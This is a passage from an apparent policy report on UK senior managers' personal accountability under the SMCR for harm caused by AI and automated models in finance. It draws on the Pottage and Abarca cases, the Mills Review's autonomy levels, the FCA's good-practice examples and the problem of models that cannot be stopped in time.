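When the responsible manager changes, it matters when the breach began and how long it lasted. Suppose one chief operations officer approves the screening model and retires two years later, and the fault occurs a month after the successor starts. If the breach lasted one night, only the successor was responsible at the time, and a month may have been too short to find the weakness. If the bank's controls had been inadequate since launch, the retired manager was in charge for most of the breach. The regulator could also act against the retired manager under the conduct rules for poor control while in post.

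### The competent manager, judged without hindsight

The FCA compares the manager with a competent senior manager who held the same position, role and responsibilities "at that time", taking all the circumstances into account. An investigator who knows that blank payee details emptied the review queue cannot assume that the manager should have foreseen it. But data feeds often break, so even without predicting that particular supplier's mistake, a competent manager could have asked what the model does when information is missing.

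The test is objective, so a manager who tried hard but fell below a competent standard can still be liable. The regulator has to prove the manager's failure. The law firm Doyle Clayton tells senior managers that they will have to show with evidence that they took all reasonable steps. This is sensible advice about keeping records, but it reverses the burden of proof.

The FCA lists 18 considerations and says that others may apply. The table groups them, with examples from the payment-screening model:

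| What the FCA considers | An example for the model |
|---|---|
| The manager's role, their time in it, the handover they received, and the firm's size and complexity | A manager who started last month may not have had time to test the off switch |
| Whether they took care over information, reached a reasonable conclusion and prepared for collective decisions | Reading the test results before a committee approves the model |
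| Whether they understood the business, sought explanations and independent advice where appropriate, assessed the risks of expansion, and watched unusual or very profitable activity | Asking which other systems will use the model's scores |
| Whether they assessed and monitored the controls they inherited and put adequate ones in place | Finding out how long it takes to stop the model at night |
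| Whether reporting lines were clear and worked, and the firm reviewed the competence of its staff | Checking that a night analyst can reach someone with authority |
| Whether any delegation was reasonable, went to a suitable person and had effective oversight | Giving the monitoring to someone who has the time and skill to do it |
| Whether they dealt promptly with problems they knew about, or should have known about, and with regulators' concerns | Following up an unexplained fall in held payments |
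| Whether they followed the firm's procedures and their other legal duties, and left an orderly handover | Telling a successor that nobody has ever timed a shutdown |

In the same guidance, the FCA promises not to discipline people for the acts of others if they delegated and supervised appropriately. It also says disciplinary action requires personal culpability, meaning conduct that was deliberate or below a reasonable standard. Formally, these paragraphs apply to cases under the conduct rules, not the duty of responsibility. The difference may matter little in practice, because a regulator relying on the duty must still prove that the manager personally failed to take reasonable steps.

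The PRA's four criteria are the same in substance, but the PRA says that its statement creates no safe harbours. The FCA offers managers more protection by promising not to act against behaviour that it considers in line with its guidance at the time. That promise helps only where the guidance covers the point at issue, and the FCA has not set out how quickly a firm must be able to stop a model used outside trading.

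### When the manager approves the model

If a bank needs 20 hours to stop its screening model after a fault, but the losses reach the bank's limit in about 16.7 hours, a manager who approves the model on those terms cannot rely on stopping it in time.

The manager's inability to intervene may therefore defeat the charge that they failed to act during the fault. But if they knew, or should have known, that nobody could stop the model in time, they had more reason to require protection before launch, which strengthens the charge that they failed to do so. A permanent cap on decisions would have kept the bank within its limit. A rule against releasing payments scored on missing data would have held the payments on the night of the blank payee details, even with nobody awake.

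Such an approval can still be reasonable. If the manager had seen the results of a realistic drill in which staff stopped the model in ten hours, they could reasonably have relied on it, even if the real stop took 20. A cap can also worsen the service at busy times, and a competent manager may accept some risk to avoid that. The regulator's case is strongest where a precaution with few drawbacks was available and the manager never considered it.

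The manager may reply that the precaution would not have worked. The Act refers to steps a person could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach, and does not expressly require the regulator to prove that the steps would have worked. But the regulator would find it hard to argue that a competent manager would have taken a step with no prospect of working. For example, it would need another argument if the only missing precaution was a cap on payment size and all the bad payments were small.

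### While the model is running

A reasonable approval can become out of date. The FCA asks whether a manager monitored the arrangements they were responsible for and whether they let the business expand without reasonably assessing the risks. Before another team starts using the screening model's scores to release business payments automatically, the manager responsible for that new use should reconsider the harm window.

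Suppose the bank first times a shutdown a year after launch and finds that it takes 20 hours. Until then, the manager might have argued they reasonably believed the model could be stopped sooner. Once they have the result, they have to respond. They might impose the cap while engineers work on faster detection, or record why the present arrangement is acceptable for another month. Doing nothing for six months would be much harder to defend, even if no fault occurred in that time.

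Lack of knowledge is only a partial defence, because the FCA also considers problems the manager should have known about. A night analyst's repeated warnings might count against a manager who had set up no way to receive them. If the manager had set up a good reporting system and a team leader had hidden the warnings, the manager would have a much better defence.

### Once the fault has begun

At the bank with the broken data feed, a charge that the manager should have intervened between 1 and 7 a.m. would probably fail, because a competent manager in the same position would also have been asleep.

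The word "continuing" matters once somebody tells the manager about the fault. From then on, the question is what the manager could reasonably do with the information and powers they had. In the slower example, where a fault costs £6,000 an hour, the bank loses £18,000 during the three hours it spends deciding whether to stop the model. The bank would have exceeded its limit even if it had decided immediately, but that alone would not justify the delay. The manager would need a good reason for it, such as the risk that a sudden stop would delay thousands of wage payments.

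Switching the model off may not end the breach. If the bank restarts it the next day with the same weakness, its controls are still inadequate, and the manager now knows why. Other models that use the same feed may also have the same fault. A&O Shearman's *New UK regulatory landscape enforcement and supervision shift* lists delayed repairs and failures to check for similar problems elsewhere in the business among the failings in recent enforcement cases. According to Howard Kennedy's *FCA Enforcement Watch*, slow or insufficient repair is one of the circumstances in which the FCA considers enforcement.

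Because refunding customers repairs harm that has already happened, it may not count as a step to avoid the breach. But the FCA takes it into account when deciding whether to act, so a manager who could do nothing at the time can still improve or damage their position over the following weeks.

### When relying on other people is reasonable

Few senior managers could examine a machine-learning model themselves, and the rules do not require it. Under the FCA's guidance, anyone they delegate to should have the capacity, competence, knowledge, seniority and skill for the task. Managers should keep an appropriate understanding of what they have delegated and seek independent expert opinion where appropriate.

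Suppose the head of data science says that engineers can stop the screening model in ten minutes. The manager might ask when the team last tried it, whether they tried it at night, and whether the ten minutes included finding the fault. If the answers are convincing but turn out to be wrong, the manager has a good defence. If the manager asks nothing, relying on the expert's title offers much less protection. Expert advice can also hurt the manager's defence, because a written warning that the off switch has never been tested is evidence of what the manager knew.

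Addleshaw Goddard points out that detailed checks may be unrealistic where a supplier keeps the workings of its model secret. That is a fair objection to expecting a manager to explain each decision the model makes. It is more reasonable to expect the bank to limit what its own software does with the model's output, since it can set and test that limit without seeing inside the model.

### Pottage: a breach by the firm was not enough

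The leading tribunal decision on reasonable steps by a senior manager predates the SMCR. It concerned John Pottage, chief executive of the UK wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS. Some employees used client accounts for unauthorised trades, and in August 2009 the firm accepted that it had broken the rules on skill and care and on management and control. It agreed to pay £8 million, as the Law Gazette recounts.

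The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, also sought to fine Pottage £100,000. It relied on a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business complied with regulatory requirements, a duty close to today's SC2. According to the Law Gazette's *Financial services*, the FSA argued that a better initial assessment and continuous monitoring would have shown him sooner that the firm's risk management had serious flaws. In the FSA's view, he should have ordered a "systematic overhaul" earlier than he did.

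In *John Pottage v The Financial Services Authority*, decided on 20 April 2012, the Upper Tribunal held that the FSA had not proved misconduct. It found that Pottage had identified the flaws and acted within a reasonable time. *Not so credible deterrence*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, stresses that the tribunal not only rejected the FSA's criticism of the timing but also found that the actions Pottage took before July 2007, as problems arose, were reasonable steps.

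The case helps a manager who responds sensibly to the problems they can see, even if a wider review would have found more. According to a summary republished by the compliance firm Comsure, it also shows that chief executives may rely on information from risk and compliance staff, but only after taking reasonable steps to probe and verify it.

Pottage's problems unfolded over months, though, so he could order reviews and change controls as he learned more. A manager whose model can exceed its loss limit overnight may not have that chance. The tribunal did not have to decide what a manager should do before launching a system that nobody could stop in time.

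### Abarca: no way back after the launch

The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, is closer to that situation. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and used computer systems belonging to Lloyds, its former owner. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it, TSB planned to move to a new platform that SABIS, Sabadell's IT business, would build and run. Abarca held SMF18 and was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. He had once led its Spanish company.

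According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca knew before the move that SABIS relied on 85 suppliers with which TSB had no direct contracts for this work. He also knew that some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, had moved early and run into trouble, but he did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to deliver the rest.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence that the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of the four suppliers that SABIS considered critical had not yet confirmed that it was ready. All but one of the confirmations came with outstanding tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he signed a statement for the board that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation could be relied on. The board's papers did not include the letter.

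TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

The PRA found that Abarca had broken its equivalent of SC2 by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS as the outsourcing rules required. It concluded that he had relied too heavily on statements that partly described intentions and expectations rather than completed work. His conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position. That wording allows for more than one acceptable decision, but he still had to examine the evidence for the one he made.

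The PRA set the penalty at 15% of his relevant annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. A 30% discount for settling reduced it to £81,620. TSB itself paid £48.65 million to the two regulators, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

Once TSB had moved its data, returning to the Lloyds platform was essentially impossible. The PRA mentions this only as background, but a manager who approves a model that nobody can stop in time is in a similar position. The PRA penalised Abarca only for failings before the move, not for failing to reverse it or for how he handled the disruption. It found that these failings had contributed significantly to the disruption, which is easier to establish than whether better checks would have prevented it.

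Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The PRA also used a conduct rule instead of the duty of responsibility, and the breach concerned oversight of a supplier rather than the inability to stop a system. Abarca had taken the risks seriously enough to play a key part in postponing the move planned for November 2017, and the PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. A manager who had questioned the supplier, obtained current test results and told the board what remained unfinished would have had a much stronger defence.

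### How often regulators have taken action

Few cases have resembled Abarca's. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* describes a later PRA action against a Mr Hunter as the second to address reasonable steps under the senior manager conduct rules. Hunter had performed some or all of the duties of chief executive, chief risk officer and chief finance officer at various times. The PRA set out what it expected of him in each role, which suggests how it might divide blame for one failure among several managers.

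The FCA also took action against Mr Prodhan, the former chief executive of Sonali Bank (UK), over controls against money laundering. The FCA's criticisms included his failure to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank identified, documented and reduced its risks, according to JD Supra. None of these cases concerned an AI model. Addleshaw Goddard says past enforcement belongs mainly to a "pre-AI era".

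The figures give a rough idea of how rarely an investigation leads to a penalty:

- Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reported 34 FCA investigations and one successful enforcement action since 2016.
- Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* gives 47 open FCA investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022.
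- City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported in 2024 that the FCA had opened 68 investigations since 2017, closed about half and issued final notices to two people.

About one in 17 closed investigations led to a final notice, according to City AM's figures. These cover investigations of senior managers for any reason, including dishonesty, but exclude the PRA's cases, so they don't show how often the duty of responsibility succeeds. No published decision appears to rest on that duty alone. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) explains that regulators can act under the duty, under the conduct rules, for knowing involvement in the firm's breach, or on a combination of these grounds.

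Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* reports that, across all enforcement, the FCA opened 33 operations in 2025/26, up from 23 the year before, and closed 36, 44% of them with no further action. The firm says the FCA now prefers to deal with problems through supervision and keeps full investigations for the most serious cases. A manager whose model fails is therefore more likely to face questions from supervisors than a fine, though an investigation that ends without action can still last years.

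### A tool that serves 95% of customers well

Addleshaw Goddard offers a hypothetical case that tests how far a good overall result protects a manager. A senior manager approves an AI tool after it performs well in a pilot. Advisers warn that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of limitations in the technology that nobody can yet overcome. The firm adopts imperfect safeguards. The average time to reach an outcome falls from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before, only faster. The tool's failures seriously harm the other 5%.

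The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers this "arguable" under the present rules. The manager acted in good faith, on evidence, after taking advice. But most customers gained only speed, while a minority suffered serious harm. It also matters how many of the 5% the old process would have failed, which the example does not specify. If staff had made serious mistakes in 4% of cases, the tool would look far better than if they had made almost none.

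Suppose also that the paper on which the manager approved the tool gave a stop time longer than the harm window. For example, the tool handles 2,000 cases a week, and in the paper's bad scenario it fails 5% of them, harming 100 customers a week. The firm's limit is 150 seriously harmed customers, so the harm window is a week and a half. Complaints would take about four weeks to reveal the problem and stopping the tool would take another week, by which time it would have harmed 500 customers.

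The FCA could first argue that the firm had broken its duties to retail customers by launching a tool with such weak protection. Its case against the manager would not need hindsight, because the risk was described in the approval paper. The advisers had said the technology's limitations could not be overcome, but the firm could still choose how many cases to give the tool. A cap of 600 a week would have reduced the harm in the bad scenario to 30 customers a week, or 150 over the five weeks. Checking a random sample of 100 decisions each week would have found about five failures a week, if reviewers could recognise them. If that had cut detection time to a week, the firm could have stopped the tool after two weeks, harming 200 people instead of 500.

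The manager's lawyers would answer that the limit of 150 was the firm's own, and that no rule required this kind of tool to have a stop time shorter than its harm window. The paper also shows that the manager took the risk seriously enough to have somebody measure it. And over five weeks, the cap would have kept 7,000 customers on the old process, waiting a month instead of two days, which could be a real hardship for someone who needs an insurance payment after a flood.

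Much would depend on how likely the bad scenario seemed at the time. If it occurred, the cap would have spared 350 people from serious harm. If the pilot suggested a 2% chance of that, the cap could be expected to spare seven people while making 7,000 wait a long time, and competent managers could disagree about whether to impose it. At a 50% chance, it could be expected to spare 175 people, and approving the tool without a cap would be very hard to defend. Even at 2%, the manager would have to explain why the firm did not at least check a sample, which would have delayed nobody.

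The added fact weakens the manager's position most if they signed the paper without comment, because the paper is then evidence that they failed to take reasonable care over information they already had. If the minutes show that they discussed the gap, compared a cap with the delays it would cause and set a date to review the decision, the paper becomes part of their defence.

A manager who never asked for the two figures would not necessarily be safer, because the FCA also considers whether managers took reasonable steps to inform themselves. But the FCA would then have to prove that a competent manager would have asked, which is harder than producing a signed paper. Until regulators say clearly that they expect the calculation, some managers may be tempted not to request it.

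## What Parliament and the regulators expect of managers who rely on autonomous AI

In January 2026 a committee of MPs asked the FCA to explain how much assurance it expects from senior managers who rely on AI. The FCA responded in October with examples of good and poor practice. The examples show managers what supervisors are likely to ask about, but they add no new requirements. A manager still has to judge how much testing is enough and how fast a model must stop.

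### What the Treasury Committee found

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, began an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. It published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, on 20 January 2026. The MPs criticised all three authorities for a wait-and-see approach that, in their view, exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. They wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on, among other things, the level of assurance it expects from senior managers for harm that AI causes. Assurance here means the evidence a manager should have that a system works and remains under control.

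Some of the evidence for the Committee's concern came from the regulators. Three quarters of the firms in a 2024 survey already used AI, but Jessica Rusu of the FCA told the MPs that it did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to the law firm BCLP. Some lawyers shared the Committee's concern. Eight days after the Committee's findings, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failures.

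The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), however, reports that respondents to an October 2022 discussion paper from the Bank and the FCA thought firms' existing governance and the SMCR were sufficient to deal with AI risks. They did see room to strengthen or clarify the approach to model risk, and few of them can have had AI agents in mind at that date.

Everyone in this debate accepts that the SMCR applies to AI, but they disagree about whether a general test gives a manager enough direction. Under the FCA's existing guidance, a chief operations officer should assess and monitor the controls in their area. The guidance doesn't specify whether one shutdown drill a year is enough, or whether a stop time of 20 hours is acceptable for a model whose losses pass the firm's limit in 17 hours. Past enforcement doesn't help much either, because none of the leading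 cases concerned an AI model.

### Why the regulators rejected AI-specific rules

The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), a call for views published a week after the MPs' report, confirmed that the FCA did not plan extra regulation for AI. The regulators' replies to the Committee, which followed in April, did not change this. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators share the view that existing frameworks already apply to AI and can deal with the risks it creates. These frameworks include the SMCR, the PRA's model risk principles, the rules on operational resilience and outsourcing, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

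The regulators did accept that firms needed more clarity about how those frameworks apply. The FCA committed in March to sharing examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

The main argument against AI-specific rules is that the technology changes too quickly for them. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech he gave as the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026) described AI as evolving faster than traditional regulation. The FCA prefers to hold firms responsible for outcomes, whatever technology they use. It makes little difference to borrowers whether a model or a member of staff made an unfair lending decision.

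The algorithmic trading rules weaken this argument. They have hardly changed in years because they specify what a firm must be able to do, such as cancel its orders immediately, however its algorithm works. The FCA could take the same approach elsewhere. For example, it could expect a firm to measure how long it takes to stop any automated process and compare that with how quickly the process could cause harm. This expectation would still be technology-neutral, because it would apply equally to a language model, a fixed formula and a spreadsheet.

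A single maximum stop time for every model would be much harder to justify, because harm builds much faster in trading than in lending. But the operational resilience rules already require firms to set their own limits on disruption, and the FCA could similarly let them set their own stop times.

Sheldon Mills, then an executive director at the FCA, said in a speech on 28 January, soon after the Committee reported, that harms "can scale in hours, not months" (Mills, 2026, *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*). Regulators had designed their frameworks assuming that firms updated systems occasionally, models behaved predictably and responsibility was clearly located within the firm. In his view, AI challenges all three.

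He then asked what reasonable steps look like when a model updates weekly, contains components that the manager doesn't directly control, or behaves differently as soon as new data arrives. He did not try to answer, because he was inviting firms to send in their views. He also gave no example of a harm that had grown in hours. Knight Capital's losses suggest that harm can grow even faster, although Metro Bank's monitoring fault lasted almost three years.

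### Whether AI needs its own senior manager

The FCA and PRA also told the Committee that firms did not need a dedicated senior management function for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects this to keep the focus at many firms on the holder of the chief operations function (SMF24), who is normally accountable for technology.

A dedicated function would have some advantages. The FCA would have one person to question, and that person could keep a complete list of the firm's models. That person would also have the authority to decide if the chief operations officer and the chief risk officer disagreed overnight about whether to stop the payment-screening model.

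But the new manager would not replace the others. Several managers can be liable for one failure under the duty of responsibility, so unless Parliament changed the test, there would be five managers to question at the bank in the example instead of four. The new manager would also need to understand the consequences of stopping payments, loans, claims and trading, and business heads might start to treat the models they use as someone else's responsibility. The second phase of SMCR reform aims to reduce the number of senior roles, which makes a new one even less likely.

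A firm can get most of the benefit without a new function by naming, for each important model, one person on duty who may stop it without asking anyone else. The present regime allows this. It would be particularly useful at smaller firms, which have no SMF24.

### The Mills Review's five levels of autonomy

The FCA's board asked Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026) presented his findings in July in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, drawing on 140 written submissions. The FCA's board and executive can accept or reject his recommendations.

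Mills describes autonomy by what is left for the human to do. His five levels cite a 2025 paper on AI agents by Feng and colleagues. The table applies them to payment screening, with invented examples, and gives his view of how well senior managers' accountability works at each level:

| Level and human role | Example in payment screening | How well the regime works, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
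| 1. Operator | An analyst asks the AI to summarise a customer's past payments | Effectively |
| 2. Collaborator | The analyst and the AI investigate a suspicious payment together | Effectively |
| 3. Consultant | The AI recommends releasing or holding each payment, and the analyst decides | Effectively, but people may need to challenge what the AI recommends |
| 4. Approver | The AI prepares a batch of payments for release, and the analyst signs it off | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
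| 5. Observer | The AI releases payments within set limits, and the analyst watches the results | Accountability is clear but harder to exercise, and control is hard to prove |

At the first three levels, a person makes or shares in each decision before it affects the customer. If something goes wrong, the manager can show who decided, what information they had and who supervised them.

Approval can become a formality when there are too many decisions. If two members of staff had to sign off the 2,000 payments an hour that the screening model handles, they would each have 3.6 seconds per payment. If a proper check takes five minutes, the bank would need 167 reviewers. With only two, it would have a record of human approval for every payment but very little scrutiny. Mills similarly warns that oversight can weaken if reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily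 on the model's output.

At the fifth level, people learn what the model has done only afterwards. Mills thinks the regulator may then be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, and the responsible managers may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control". He attributes these risks to models that are hard to interpret and whose performance drifts, and thinks they could arise at both of the top levels if the FCA does not provide guidance.

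The SMCR settles who is accountable even when a firm fails to allocate a responsibility, because the chief executive then answers for it. It is harder to say what that manager should have done about a system that made thousands of decisions before anyone looked at them.

Mills doesn't expect every use of AI to reach the fifth level. He thinks retail firms will automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and keep stronger controls over actions that are high-value or important to a customer.

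### What the levels leave out

The boundary between the third and fourth levels is less clear than it looks in the table. In one place Mills says that at the consultant level the AI recommends and the human decides. Elsewhere he says that the AI leads while the human gives guidance, and even that the AI carries out tasks and asks for help when necessary. If the human decides, a manager can point to that decision. But if the AI leads or carries out tasks itself, it may have acted before consulting anyone, which makes the claim that the regime works effectively at this level less convincing.

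The levels also don't measure how fast harm can grow. A level-five model that sorts customers' spending into categories could make mistakes for weeks without much damage. At Citigroup, a trader personally approved the mistaken basket of shares, as a level-four system would require, and the algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. So a manager needs to know both the level of autonomy and the harm window.

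The fifth level is already partly in use. Very few firms in the 2026 survey had AI agents that act with little human involvement, but a conventional system such as the payment-screening model releases low-scoring payments without human approval.

### What Mills recommends on reasonable steps

The third of the Review's seven priority recommendations deals with accountability. Mills recommends that the FCA consider doing the following:

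- Track how firms move towards systems that people only approve or observe.
- Clarify how existing rules apply to these systems, including how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps.
- Expect better evidence of control, such as testing that continues after launch and controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds.
- Use what supervisors learn to decide whether the rules themselves need to change.

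He also wants firms to rely less on one-time validation, because a model may change or drift afterwards. He thinks clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make firms more confident about adopting autonomous AI. A manager who does not know what the FCA would consider reasonable may refuse to approve a useful system, or may approve it anyway.

The recommendation leaves most of the detail to the FCA. Mills gives the FCA three to six months for a separate review of which AI services it should regulate, but he sets no date for clarifying reasonable steps. His proposed controls would help a firm detect a fault, but he does not say how quickly the firm should then be able to stop it.

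Firms broadly supported this approach. According to Mills, no firm argued that the accountability model for senior managers should change, although many were considering how they would comply as they automated more. Firms wanted the FCA to explain how the existing rules apply. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, asked for "targeted clarity" on specific uses of AI, particularly where a firm depends on complex supply chains and unregulated technology companies.

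Some of TheCityUK's members wanted the FCA to publish non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others thought it should clarify the rules only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem. The second group's caution is understandable, since an investigator could later treat an example as the minimum that every competent manager should have done. But support from firms is weak evidence that managers have enough direction, because a manager who could face a personal fine may want to know the standard in advance even if the firm prefers flexibility.

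### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published its examples on 19 October 2026. It based them on its supervisory work, its discussions with firms and others, and its AI Lab, where firms can test new systems. It had also surveyed firms online in the spring about what was working and where they had difficulties. The examples apply to AI that a firm builds itself, buys from a supplier or receives as part of another product, and to tools that only help staff make decisions.

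The FCA has published 20 short case studies on AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which quotes the regulator as calling its examples "illustrative, non-exhaustive". The FCA intends to update them as practice develops. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that they create no new regulatory expectations and that each firm should decide what is proportionate to its own use of AI. Before they were published, Ropes & Gray (2026) expected them to become the FCA's practical benchmark for firms.

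The examples' status matters because the FCA has promised not to act against behaviour in line with its guidance. A manager who had followed one of the examples could cite that as evidence of acting reasonably. But the FCA could reply that the example was only an illustration and that the manager should have noticed how their own model differed.

The table sets out what the FCA encourages, as National Law Review and The Paypers report it, beside questions that the manager responsible for the payment-screening model would still have to answer:

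| Subject | What the FCA encourages | What the manager still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their area, with expert help where needed | Whether to accept the data science team's test results or pay someone independent to repeat them |
| Human oversight | Meaningful oversight by trained people, not a box-ticking exercise | How many payments one reviewer can properly check in an hour |
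| Escalation | Continuous monitoring, with clear routes and triggers for raising a problem | How far held payments must fall before somebody wakes the manager |
| Fallbacks | Stress tests, alternatives if the AI fails, and an understanding of any reliance on one supplier or model | How long the alternative has to cope, and with how many staff |

The FCA is most critical of firms that introduced AI tools before working out how to govern them. When risks emerged at these firms, nobody had a clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. According to National Law Review, some firms also lacked a formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, so their records were incomplete.

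The order matters to a senior manager because the simplest protections, such as a cap on the number of decisions or a rule against acting on missing data, are easiest to add while engineers are still building the system. Also, if an investigator later asks why the manager thought the model was safe to launch, a document written at the time is much more persuasive than one written after the fault.

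The FCA gives the example of a firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before launch. Such a panel could have asked what the screening model would do with blank payee details, but it would not have helped when somebody needed to stop the model at one in the morning.

Mondaq advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. The advice would be more useful if it also covered who can stop the model and how long it took them the last time they tried.

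The examples create no new expectations, so they can't set a maximum stop time for lending or payment models, which had none before. A firm that follows the FCA's advice on stress tests and fallbacks could still measure its own stop time, but the FCA leaves the firm to decide whether that time is short enough.

### How far this answers the Committee

The FCA beat the Committee's deadline by about ten weeks, and its examples cover both consumer protection and accountability. But the MPs asked about the level of assurance expected of senior managers, and the FCA has mainly described the kinds of assurance it likes to see. It advises managers to seek expertise where needed, but they can't tell from this advice when they need it or how much checking is enough.

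Lawyers disagree about how useful the result is. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA sets clear expectations and gives valuable insight into what supervisors will examine. Rundle (2026) argues in an Investment Week opinion column, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, that the findings reveal little about what regulators expect. Both views are defensible. The findings give a compliance team a good list of topics to prepare for a supervisory visit, but they offer little new help to a manager deciding whether to approve a model that takes 20 hours to stop.

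The FCA gave evidence to the Committee again on 13 October, six days before it published the examples. Rathi told the MPs that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI and wanted to make full use of those it had. Mills had recommended that the FCA consider asking the government for wider powers, mostly to deal with technology companies outside its remit. But he also thought that the FCA could clarify reasonable steps within the existing framework, so a lack of powers does not explain why managers have no clear standard for stopping a model.

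It is uncertain whether the FCA will go further. The Paypers reports that the FCA is building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, focusing on testing and monitoring rather than more consultation. The six include his recommendation on accountability, since the only exception is his proposal for a new public service to help people manage their money. The FCA plans to keep updating its examples, so it could add one in which a firm times a shutdown, compares the result with the harm window and decides to impose a cap. The example would not bind anyone, but it would show managers that the FCA considers the exercise worthwhile.

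### Reporting AI failures and near-misses

The FCA's plans for incident reporting may eventually provide some of the missing evidence. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the speech that accompanied the October examples, Rusu (2026) said that major incident reporting would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. She called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority and said that the government's AI minister regarded it as increasingly important to national security.

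Much will depend on how the FCA defines a near-miss. Suppose the payment-screening model receives blank payee details at 1am, but a rule holds every affected payment and an engineer repairs the feed by 2am. No fraudster receives any money, and customers barely notice the delay. The incident rules that take effect in March 2027 use thresholds based on impact, so an event like this might not be reportable. To capture it, the FCA would need to consider what could have happened if the payments had not been held. It would also have to exclude routine cases, such as a model holding 100 suspicious payments an hour as intended.

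Near-miss reports would be most valuable if they recorded when the fault began, when somebody noticed it and when its effects stopped. Firms cannot easily tell at present whether their stop times are typical. If the FCA collected even a few dozen such reports, it could tell managers, for example, that most banks stop a payment model within two hours and that 20 hours is unusually slow. The comparison with a competent manager would then rest partly on evidence of how quickly other firms stop their models.

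Some managers may worry that a near-miss report will be used against them. The report shows that the manager knew about a weakness, so doing nothing would be hard to defend if the same fault later caused a loss. That could tempt a firm to classify a near-miss as a routine fault. But hiding a serious weakness could break the senior managers' conduct rule on disclosure. The FCA could reduce the temptation by making clear that it will give credit for prompt reports followed by repairs.

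Reports could also protect firms that have not yet had the problem. Mills warns that a fault in a widely used model could spread quickly across the financial system, and recommends that the authorities consider a joint plan for responding to AI incidents that affect several firms. If one bank caught a faulty supplier update before it released any payments, and the FCA passed on the warning quickly enough, other banks using the same model might have a few hours to switch to their fallbacks.

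## Whether blame is fair without the power to stop

A manager whose model acts too fast for anything to stop it in time can object that punishment would be unfair, even if the SMCR allows it. Loftus, general counsel at the wealth manager St James's Place, observes in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* that AI works faster than any human oversight team can, while a named individual stays legally accountable for the outcome.

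### The control objection

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are blameworthy only for what they could control.
2. The manager could not control the model during the fault.
3. The manager is therefore not blameworthy for the harm.

The first premise has wide support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided, or one caused by events they had no control over. The second premise is plainly true of the manager who was asleep when the bank's payment-screening model began to receive blank payee details.

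But the premises refer to different times. The events that led to the bad payments include the decision to launch the model, and the manager was awake for that. The conclusion follows only if the first premise limits blame to what people could control when the harm occurred. That premise would also excuse a driver who falls asleep at the wheel and crashes, since nobody can steer while asleep.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

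Philosophers call this reply tracing, because it traces responsibility for a later inability back to the choice that produced it. The driver is blameworthy for continuing to drive after feeling drowsy. Tracing applies only if, at the time of the earlier choice, the person had a real alternative, knew or should have known that the choice might leave them unable to prevent this kind of harm, and chose unreasonably given what they knew. Without the third condition, someone who took a sleeping pill at bedtime would be to blame for not hearing a neighbour's smoke alarm.

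A manager might approve the screening model knowing that it cannot be stopped quickly enough to keep losses within the bank's limit. The first two conditions are met if the manager could have delayed the launch or insisted on a safeguard. The third depends on how much the safeguards would have cost and how likely a fault seemed, which is close to the existing legal test for reasonable steps.

The engineers built the slow off switch, as the manager might point out, but it harms nobody until someone puts the model in charge of payments.

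If managers are blamed for the earlier choice to approve a model, the blame should not grow with the loss. Suppose two banks approve identical models on identical terms, and the data feed breaks at only one of them. Both managers took the same risk and deserve the same criticism, but the FCA is likely to investigate only one. Philosophers call this moral luck. The law could treat the two alike, since a breach doesn't require a loss, but supervisors are much less likely to find the weakness at the bank where the feed kept working.

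### When tracing fails

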